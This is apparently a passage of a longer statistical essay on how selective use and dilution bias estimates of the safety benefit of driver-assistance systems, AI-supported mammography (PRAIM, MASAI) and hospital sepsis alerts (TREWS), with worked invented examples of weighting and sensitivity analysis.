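Counting every mile dilutes the system's measured effect, because the system is off for most of them. Suppose drivers use a system on 20% of their miles, mostly on freeways, and those miles would produce 10% of their crashes without the system. If the system prevents 30% of those crashes, it reduces total crashes by only 3%.

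| Crashes (invented) | Miles where drivers use the system | All other miles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars without the system | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cars with the system | 70 | 900 | 970 |

The total falls by only 3%. As a formula:

change in all crashes = share of crashes that would happen where drivers use the system × change in crashes there

A system that people use on the safest roads has even less room to affect the total number of crashes, because those roads account for a smaller share of crashes than of miles.

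The formula also shows how much a null result can rule out. Suppose a study of the invented system finds no difference in total crashes, with a 95% range from 5% fewer to 5% more. A regulator can then conclude that making the system available changes total crashes by at most 5%. But dividing by the 10% share gives a range for the effect where the system is used of 50% fewer crashes to 50% more, so a driver can't tell from the study whether switching it on is a good idea. The division also assumes that having the system changes nothing while it is off.

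The invented numbers are fairly close to the real ones. Cicchino (2024) notes in *Convenience or safety system* that only 6% of police-reported American crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates, the crashes that partial automation is most likely to prevent. If drivers used a perfect system for half of their interstate driving, it would prevent 3% of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some of those.

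### The BMW and Nissan studies

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with and without partial automation. It studied ProPILOT Assist on model year 2018–2019 Nissan Rogues and Driving Assistant Plus on 2013–2017 BMWs. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction.

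BMWs with collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cars with partial automation again showed no further reduction. HLDI had to count claims from every kind of road, including car parks, which diluted any effect the systems had on freeways and made a null result likely.

Cicchino, at IIHS, narrowed the comparison to rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads such as freeways, using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. HLDI supplied mileage estimated from odometer readings. The analysis controlled for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. For BMWs, it also controlled for the model and some headlight features. The baseline cars were the same models with emergency braking or lane-departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts out of its lane.

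| Crash rate with partial automation ÷ rate with crash avoidance alone (95% range) | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Something other than ProPILOT probably made the equipped Rogues safer. They had a quarter fewer of these crashes on freeways, but the gap was at least as wide on slow roads, where the lane centering works only behind another vehicle and drivers seldom use adaptive cruise control. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because the freeway gap in lane departures was wider after dark, with a ratio of 0.57. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated anywhere from poor to acceptable, and nobody had a record of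 which headlights each car had.

The freeway gap is also suspiciously large. Even if ProPILOT worked perfectly, it would have to be on in at least 26% of the situations that lead to rear-end crashes to prevent 26% of them. Nobody knows how much Rogue owners used it, but in a field trial of Volvo's similar system, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version.

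The slow-road check is itself limited, as Cicchino acknowledges, because the odometer readings give total mileage, not mileage by type of road. If equipped Rogues did 40% of their driving on freeways and the others 30%, and slow roads made up the same share of each group's non-freeway driving, correcting for that would lower the rear-end ratio on freeways to about 0.56 and raise the slow-road ratio to about 0.67. ProPILOT could then explain some of the freeway gap. So the check is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to the system, but it doesn't show that the system has no effect.

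The BMW result is compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm. Suppose owners used Driving Assistant Plus on 18% of their freeway driving, the figure for a General Motors system discussed below, and crashes would otherwise have been spread evenly over their freeway miles. A system that prevented every crash while it was on would then produce a ratio of 0.82, which is well inside the range. Under the same assumptions, the upper limit of 1.17 would mean that crashes nearly doubled while the system was on.

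When IIHS (2024) announced the findings, its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". These studies give no good evidence of a safety benefit, but they couldn't have detected a moderate benefit or harm. They also cover early designs, which Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

### Super Cruise and the shortage of crashes

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, mainly freeways. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs with and without it. All the cars had the same emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot features, so the comparison avoids much of the bundling of features that affects the Nissan results.

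The Super Cruise study covered 2,351 crashes in 12 states, but only 276 were on roads where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved cars that had it. The researchers used crashes in which the car was hit from behind on those roads as a stand-in for mileage. By that measure, the odds of a sideswipe were 1.85 times as high for equipped cars as for unequipped ones, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 5.44. For running into the car ahead, the ratio was 0.60, with a range of 0.11 to 3.21. The excess of sideswipes nearly disappeared when the researchers used sideswipes on other roads as the stand-in, so Super Cruise probably didn't cause it.

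GM could also check the cars' own data for eight relevant crashes, and Super Cruise had been on around the time of one of them. Drivers had Super Cruise on for an estimated 18% of their driving on compatible motorways. Leslie and colleagues took that estimate from *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, for which LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data over the air from thousands of cars. One crash in eight (12.5%) is a little under 18%, but the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate with Super Cruise on runs from close to zero to about five times the rate with it off.

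Leslie and colleagues calculated how many crashes a better study would need. If half of the cars had a system that prevented 20% of relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it all the time, 201 crashes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If drivers used it a fifth of the time, the observable reduction would fall to 4% and the study would need 4,951 crashes, about 25 times as many. With only a quarter of the cars equipped, it would need 14,542.

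More cars on the road will help, but owners differ widely in how much they use the system, which an average doesn't show. LeBlanc and colleagues found that 28% of the cars with Super Cruise were never driven with it on. Nearly half of the rest had it on for less than a tenth of their distance on compatible roads. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, a second study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, followed 5,829 cars from model year 2021. If researchers linked records like these to crashes, they could compare equipped cars whose drivers rarely use the system with those whose drivers use it often, although the drivers' own choices would again affect the comparison.

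### Why emergency braking shows up clearly

Dilution is a much smaller problem for automatic emergency braking, which is on by default, works on most kinds of road and acts when a crash is about to happen. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) cites observations of equipped vehicles in which 93% had emergency braking active. In Cicchino's Rogue data, emergency braking with collision warning was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes on freeways, so the method can detect a large effect when there is one.

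The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The researchers had no mileage data, so they used the number of crashes in which cars were struck from behind as a stand-in, a method called induced exposure. The middle column below was newly calculated from their crash counts, before any adjustment.

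| Feature and crash type | Raw reduction | Adjusted reduction (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking, running into the car ahead | 58% | 49% (48–50%) |
| Lane warning and lane keeping, leaving the road | 32% | 5% (3–8%) |
| The same plus lane centering, leaving the road | 40% | 4% (1–8%) |

Lane keeping nudges a drifting car back, while lane centering steers continuously and is the feature that counts as partial automation. Adding lane centering made no visible improvement, since 4% and 5% are indistinguishable here. The package with lane centering also did worst on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where people would probably use it most. As with Super Cruise, the 4% covers all driving by equipped cars, so lane centering could still have a useful effect while it is on that this figure doesn't show.

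The two columns also show how much cars with these systems differ from cars without them. In the raw counts, cars with the package that includes lane centering have 40% fewer road departures. Nearly all of that difference disappears once the researchers account for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other recorded conditions. If unrecorded differences, such as how carefully people drive, account for another four percentage points, the lane package has no remaining effect. Those differences would have to be far larger to explain the 49% reduction for emergency braking.

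Injury data show a similar pattern. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that emergency braking reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. For road departures of that severity, it estimates a reduction of 9.2% with lane keeping alone and 10.6% with lane centering added.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) got similar results for General Motors alone. It matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. Emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%, and lane keeping reduced injury crashes in which a single car left the road by 14%. Its summary has no estimate for Super Cruise.

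### What else comes with the equipment

Features usually come in packages, so one feature can seem to prevent crashes that another prevented. In the BMW claims data, adaptive cruise control seemed to prevent crashes. Cicchino then found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used both a camera and radar. On some models it worked at all speeds, while the version on cars without adaptive cruise control worked only up to 35 mph. IIHS could not separate the effects of the two features, so it left BMW's rear-end crashes out of its study.

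Good comparison cars are also getting scarce. According to GM (2026), emergency braking and lane keeping are now standard even on its American models that cost less than $30,000. The remaining cars without these features are mostly older, which adds to the overlap problem. PARTS had so few unequipped cars from model years 2020 on that it estimated how much safer newer cars are regardless of these features, assuming that the trend from 2015 to 2019 had continued, and subtracted that estimate.

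Controlling for too much can also bias the comparison. PARTS and UMTRI both control for whether the police recorded the driver as distracted, which is reasonable for emergency braking. But Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more or did other things more often. If lane centering causes some crashes by encouraging distraction, comparing only equally distracted drivers hides part of the harm.

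The newest PARTS report, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which equipped cars make up an unusually large share of crashes. For the package with lane centering, these include road departures by drivers aged 65 or over. That could mean the package helps older drivers less, or that older people who buy it differ from other older drivers. PARTS treats such patterns as leads for further research and still can't tell whether any system was on when a crash happened.

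### The 40% claim for Tesla's Autosteer

The best-known estimate of this kind came from a regulator, NHTSA, in January 2017, when it closed its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. Its report stated that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the lane-centering part of Autopilot, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles. Tesla supplied the data, and NHTSA didn't publish them.

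Quality Control Systems, a small research firm in Maryland, sued for the data and published its analysis in February 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The data covered 43,781 cars, but only 5,714 of them had complete mileage for the periods before and after Autosteer was installed. In those cars, the rate of airbag deployments rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The drop NHTSA reported came from the cars with incomplete mileage.

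Such gaps can make the crash rate appear to fall when it hasn't changed. Suppose cars crash once per million miles both before and after they get Autosteer. They have 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before installation, but 4 million of those miles are missing from the records. The recorded rate before installation is then 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million. If the later mileage is complete, the recorded rate afterwards is 1.0 per million, and Autosteer appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

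NHTSA had already distanced itself from the 40% decrease in 2018, when it told Reuters that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was and had made only a cursory comparison to see whether cars with it crashed more. When Quality Control Systems published its reanalysis, the agency said it was reviewing the work. Tesla objected that the reanalysis excluded most of the cars. That is a fair reason to distrust the 59% increase, because the cars with complete records were 13% of the total and not a random sample, but it doesn't make the 40% decrease more credible.

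Both figures compare the periods before and after installation, whether or not drivers ever switched Autosteer on. This dilutes any effect of Autosteer, which alone should have raised doubts about a 40% fall. By the ratios discussed earlier for Autopilot, freeways account for between 12% and 30% of serious crashes. Even a perfect Autosteer, used on every freeway mile, couldn't have removed 40% of the total unless owners also used it heavily on other roads.

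## German breast screening, where radiologists chose when to use AI

In a German study of breast screening called PRAIM, researchers knew which X-rays radiologists had read with AI support, whereas police reports on car crashes rarely record whether a driver assistance system was on. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and some looked at its assessment before choosing.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whose scans were read by 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women, and nobody used it for the other 201,079. The sites seem fairly typical of Germany. They found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women and called back 42 of every 1,000 for further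 tests. The national figures for 2021 were 6.1 and 42, according to the federal radiation protection office's report *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (BfS, 2025).

### Two readers and two viewers

German screening uses *double reading*, in which two radiologists independently examine the four X-ray images taken of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for tests such as ultrasound. The study's two main outcomes were the detection rate, meaning confirmed cancers per 1,000 women screened, and the recall rate. Most recalls are false alarms, so the goal is to find more cancers without recalling more women.

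The AI, made by the German company Vara, scored every scan in advance, but radiologists saw the results only if they used Vara's viewer, the software that displays the images. The viewer tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the list of scans to read. The most suspicious 1.5% had a "safety net". If the radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert that highlighted the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again. The remaining scans had neither a tag nor an alert.

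Two radiologists read each scan, and each chose separately whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary software. A scan went into the AI group if at least one of them submitted a report from Vara's viewer. In 59% of the AI group only one did, so the study mostly measures what happens when one of the two readers has AI support.

### How the choice of viewer biased the rates

In feedback sessions during the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the scans tagged normal, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched partly because enlarging all four images at once helps with a suspicious scan, and Vara's viewer couldn't do that for part of the study. Consensus conferences also ran more smoothly when all the readers had marked the images in the same software.

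As a result, 59.4% of the scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Only 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers were in scans tagged normal, so the choice of viewer lowered the detection rate in the AI group and raised it in the control group. Going by the published counts, the different shares of normal-tagged scans would have put the AI group's detection rate about 13% below the control group's even if the AI had no effect. They also lowered the AI group's recall rate, because radiologists recall few women whose scans have a normal tag. The bias made the AI look worse at finding cancer but better at avoiding false alarms.

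*PRAIM Studie*, a copy of the paper with its supplementary figures, gives a similar example in which a gap in uptake (61.7% versus 66.8%) is enough to create a false difference of 13.6% in detection.

The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis plan. They simulated data containing the bias, tried several methods on them, and kept the only one that gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. Changing the plan mid-study can let researchers pick a method that makes their results look better, but choosing it on simulated data reduces that risk. They have also published their code and data. Vara paid for the study, helped design it and write it up, and employs three of the authors.

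### Propensity scores and overlap weights

The method starts with a *propensity score*, the estimated chance that a scan is read with AI, given what the researchers know about it. Eisemann and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate it from the AI's tag (normal or not) and the "reader set", which is the combination of radiologists who read the scan. Radiologists differ in skill, in how readily they recall women, and in how much they like the software, so the reader set is a confounder too.

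The next step is to weight the scans. *Overlap weighting*, which *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) introduced, weights each case by its chance of having ended up in the opposite group. If e is the propensity score:

weight of a scan read with AI = 1 − e

weight of a scan read without AI = e

In an invented example, radiologists read 10,000 scans with a normal tag and 10,000 without. They use the AI for 80% of the tagged scans and 40% of the untagged ones.

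| Invented example | Scans | Cancers found | Weight | Weighted scans | Weighted cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal tag, with AI | 8,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| Normal tag, without AI | 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| No tag, with AI | 4,000 | 48 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 28.8 |
| No tag, without AI | 6,000 | 60 | 0.4 | 2,400 | 24.0 |

The AI makes no difference to detection in scans tagged normal and raises it by 20% in the others, from 10 to 12 cancers per 1,000. But the raw rates are 4.3 per 1,000 with AI (52 cancers in 12,000 scans) and 7.6 per 1,000 without it (61 in 8,000), so the AI seems to miss almost half the cancers. After weighting, both groups have the same number of scans of each kind. The rates become 7.4 per 1,000 with AI (29.6 cancers in 4,000 scans) and 6.2 per 1,000 without it (24.8 in 4,000), so detection is 19% higher with AI.

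An older method, inverse probability weighting, weights each scan by 1 divided by the probability of the choice the readers made. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 99% of their scans, each scan they read without it would count 100 times, and a single cancer among those scans could shift the overall result. Overlap weights never exceed 1, which was useful in PRAIM because some reader sets used Vara's viewer almost always and others hardly ever. The published totals imply that only 325 of the 547 reader sets had scans in both groups. The other 222 cannot be used to compare AI with ordinary reading by the same people.

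Overlap weighting also changes which scans the result applies to. As *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (2025) explains, it weights each kind of scan by e × (1 − e), where e is the probability that readers use the AI. The weight is 0.25 when readers use the AI half the time and about 0.01 when they use it 99% of the time. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability weights* (2020) connects such weights with clinical equipoise, where doctors could reasonably choose either treatment. PRAIM's main estimate therefore applies mostly to scans by readers who divided their work between the two viewers, and is neither the effect on scans where the AI was used nor the effect on all scans. Inverse weighting, with the most extreme scores left out, gave similar results, so the choice of weighting probably matters little here.

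### What the correction changed

The "tag only" rows in the table below are a new calculation from the study's published counts. The calculation standardises both groups to the same mix of tagged and untagged scans but does not adjust for who read the scans.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% higher |
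| Cancers found, adjusted for tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | 23% higher |
| Cancers found, weighted for tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% higher (5.7% to 30.8% higher) |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% higher |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | 28% higher |
| Recalls, weighted for tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% lower (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher) |

The AI group has the higher detection rate in all three comparisons, and the correction more than doubles its lead. But radiologists in the AI group recalled more women among both tagged and untagged scans, and the excess disappears only when the analysis also accounts for who read the scans. This is probably because the readers who recalled many women also used the AI a lot. That is a good reason to adjust for reader set, but the claim that recalls were unchanged depends almost entirely on that adjustment.

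Several variations of the analysis gave similar results. The AI group had more women with dense breasts (36% against 31%), whose cancers are harder to see. Adding density, age, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the propensity score left the detection gain at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. The researchers also compared scans within each combination of reader set and tag, because only some radiologists switched viewers according to the tag and a simple regression can miss such differences.

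### What the weighting could have missed

Weighting balances only recorded differences. A radiologist might open an untagged scan in Vara's viewer, notice something doubtful and switch to the ordinary software for a closer look. If the other reader also used ordinary software, any cancer found would count for the control group, much as a crash after a late takeover can count as human driving. This would hide some of the AI's benefit. Readers who saw that a scan had no normal tag before they switched might also read it more carefully, which would have the same effect. But a radiologist who was already uneasy about a scan might choose the AI for a second opinion, which would exaggerate the benefit.

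Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, object that radiologists who opted for AI may differ in experience, workload or caseload from those who didn't. They rate the certainty of evidence from PRAIM and four other non-randomised studies as very low. Differences in experience matter less than this objection suggests, because at least 108 of the 119 radiologists contributed to both groups and the weighting compares scans read by the same people. A more serious concern is how each radiologist chose which scans to read with AI.

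One check is the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole result. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula, where RR is the ratio of the two rates:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

PRAIM's detection ratio of 1.176 has an E-value of 1.63, meaning that a hidden confounder could account for the whole result if it were linked to both AI use and cancer detection by risk ratios of 1.63. For the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.057, the E-value is only 1.30.

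These figures assume that both links are equally strong, which can be misleading here. The formula comes from a more general bound in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). If a confounder is a times as common in one group and multiplies the chance of the outcome by b, it can distort the ratio by at most:

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

The AI's tag shows why a feature's link to the study group and its link to cancer need separate attention. Untagged scans were only 1.15 times as common in the control group as in the AI group, but they were about 83 times as likely as tagged scans to lead to a cancer diagnosis. These figures give a bound of 1.15, close to the bias that the difference in mix produced. A hidden feature that predicted cancer as well as the tag did would have to be only 1.18 times as common in the AI group as in the control group to account for the whole detection gain. But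 it would have to make cancer more common in the AI group, whereas the behaviour that radiologists described would make it less common.

*A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) adapts the E-value to studies that test whether a treatment is worse by more than a set margin. PRAIM allowed the recall rate to be up to 10% higher with AI, and the upper confidence limit was 1.7% higher. A bias of about 8% would raise that limit to the margin, which corresponds to an E-value of 1.38. Adjusting for readers changed the recall comparison by much more than 8%, so an unrecorded difference with a much weaker effect could overturn the non-inferiority finding.

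Another check uses a *negative control*, an outcome that the same hidden differences would affect but the AI could not. In PRAIM, crossing the safety net's alert threshold could serve as one. The AI scored every scan whichever viewer the radiologists used, so their choice couldn't change whether a scan crossed the threshold. Among untagged scans, 3.7% crossed it in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, a gap too large to be due to chance. If such scans were 30 times as likely to contain a detectable cancer as other untagged scans (an invented figure), this gap alone would raise the AI group's detection rate by about 6%. Comparing the same readers may remove the gap, since some sites may see more suspicious scans. A weighted comparison of alert rates would show whether it does.

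Eisemann and colleagues report neither an E-value nor a negative-control outcome, and Ciurescu and colleagues base their judgement on standard checklists for bias. The PRAIM researchers did run a placebo analysis, replacing real AI use with a fake intervention that should have no effect. It produced a difference of 0.8%, with a range from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher, which they took to indicate no residual confounding. That conclusion is too strong, because a fake intervention reproduces only the reasons for choosing AI that the analysts put into it, and the range is wide enough to include a bias more than half as large as the detection gain.

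The safety net also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the control group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. Without these cases the AI group would have had 1,475 cancers, so the alerts increased detection by at most 14%. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some. However, among scans tagged normal, readers found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. If that gap isn't due to chance, the tag led readers to overlook about 16 cancers, far fewer than the alerts may have added.

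### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so radiologists did not choose when to use it. It enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the readers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two.

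*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's three main analyses. In the full group, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided on AI use | Radiologists, for each scan | Random assignment |
| Readers per scan with AI | Two | One for most scans, two for the riskiest |
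| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Difference in detection (95% range) | +18% (+6% to +31%) | +29% (+9% to +51%) |
| Difference in recalls (95% range) | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) | +8% (−1% to +17%) |

The trial's latest report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), covers *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just under the trial's limit of 1.20, so by that standard the AI-supported group did not do meaningfully worse. AusDoc's headline presents the 12% reduction as established, but the range includes no change. The AI-supported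 group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the smallest size class (38 against 48).

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, the higher detection rate alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Per 1,000 women, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have become interval cancers. Some of them would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that the trial wasn't designed to measure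 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### How far the two studies support each other

MASAI makes it less likely that selective engagement explains all of PRAIM's detection gain, because an AI-supported workflow also found more cancers when radiologists did not choose which scans received it. Ciurescu and colleagues see a pattern typical of confounding in the literature, since the combined detection gain is 22% in five non-randomised studies and only 13% in three randomised or paired trials. But the gain was larger in MASAI, the strongest of the trials, than in PRAIM, and the range around the 13% estimate runs from a 17% loss to a 55% gain.

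The agreement between MASAI and PRAIM is poor evidence that PRAIM's corrected estimate is the right size. The studies tested different software. MASAI also replaced one of the two readers for most scans, while PRAIM kept both and usually gave the AI to one of them, so there is no reason to expect the same gain. If the true gain in PRAIM were 8% and hidden bias had added the rest, both studies would still show a gain.

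PRAIM and MASAI also seem to have found different kinds of extra cancer. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which in some women never become dangerous. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8% (range: 4.3% loss to 21.3% gain). In MASAI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. PRAIM's researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to see whether the extra detections lead to fewer interval cancers.

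Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck, PRAIM's senior author, told AuntMinnieEurope that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up double reading by humans when radiologists use AI. Only MASAI tested that, and it kept a second reader for the scans with the highest scores. PRAIM can't show what happens without a second radiologist, because two radiologists read every woman's scans.

Screening sites could test PRAIM's correction directly by assigning the AI viewer at random in some reading sessions and letting radiologists choose whether to use it in others. Researchers could then weight the scans from the sessions where radiologists chose and check whether the result matches the one from the randomized sessions. The Windows release that Young and Dillon studied allowed a similar comparison, because some users chose a feature and others received it at random.

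## Hospital warning systems and the alerts that clinicians act on

Hospital warning systems score every patient automatically, but doctors and nurses choose which alerts to answer. Because an alert can help a patient only if someone acts on it, evaluators may judge a system by comparing patients whose alerts staff answered promptly with those whose alerts they left waiting. This comparison is open to selective engagement bias, because the reasons for a slow response may also affect whether the patient survives.

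### From a score to an alert

The study protocol *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes three parts of the system at Stanford Hospital in California: a prediction model, a way of delivering its predictions to staff, and a routine for responding. The model is a logistic regression from Epic, which sells hospital records software. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using the latest values of 31 measures from the patient's record. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the patient's nurse and doctor.

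A warning model can seem accurate because it uses data recorded after clinicians have noticed the problem. Epic sells a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% when using data from before they ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. An evaluation based only on acknowledged alerts would cover about one in eight, and staff would have chosen which ones.

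### The TREWS study

The best-known study of alerts that clinicians answered is about the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was developed at Johns Hopkins University to detect sepsis. When TREWS flags a patient, a clinician is supposed to review the case and either confirm or dismiss the suspected sepsis. Adams, Henry and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before anyone had started antibiotics.

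The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with all the others, adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% range 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply adjusted death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

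Every patient in this comparison had a TREWS alert, so the 18.7% is not the reduction in deaths a hospital could expect from installing TREWS. Doctors without it would still recognise many cases of sepsis themselves. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless describes the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The study was prospective, but the clinicians' behaviour determined each patient's group.

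### Why some alerts wait

Clinicians can easily confirm a sepsis alert for a patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure. A patient who is only confused and tired may wait longer for confirmation, and may also get the right treatment later because the diagnosis is harder. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* mentions another possibility, that patients whose alerts were confirmed late had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without an alert. Clinicians who answer alerts quickly may also be more attentive in general. All of these would make prompt confirmation look more useful than it is. But clinicians may also hurry to the patients who look sickest, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful and is a good reason to adjust for severity.

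A fairly ordinary unmeasured difference between the patients could explain the whole result. The adjusted death rate was 1.23 times as high among patients whose alerts weren't promptly confirmed. By the bounding formula applied earlier to German breast screening, a feature that was twice as common among these patients and doubled their risk of death could produce a ratio of up to 1.33. Vague symptoms might be such a feature, to the extent that the recorded measures of severity don't capture them.

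Adams and colleagues had a reasonable defence. They described the result as an association, adjusted for severity, and excluded patients already on antibiotics, whose infections clinicians had recognised and begun treating before the alert. They also found a larger difference among patients whom TREWS additionally flagged as high risk, as one would expect if early treatment saves lives. But an attentive clinician or a well-staffed ward would probably matter most for those patients too.

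### Surviving long enough to be confirmed

A patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has reviewed it, is counted in the group without prompt confirmation. This creates *immortal time bias*, so called because, by definition, nobody in the other group can have died before a clinician responded.

Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger an alert, 18% of them die, and confirmation makes no difference. Clinicians would reach 600 of them within three hours if none died first. Of those 600, 12 die in the first three hours, six of them before the clinician arrives.

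| Invented example | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician would respond within three hours | 600 | 108 | 18.0% |
| Clinician would respond later or never | 400 | 72 | 18.0% |
| Recorded as confirmed within three hours | 594 | 102 | 17.2% |
| Recorded as not confirmed within three hours | 406 | 78 | 19.2% |

Moving six deaths from one group to the other creates a gap of 2 percentage points. For this effect to create the whole 3.3-point gap in the TREWS study, about 18% of all the deaths would have to occur in the first three hours after the alert, which seems far too many. Immortal time therefore probably explains only a small part of the TREWS result. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing only patients who are still alive three hours after the alert and counting deaths from then on.

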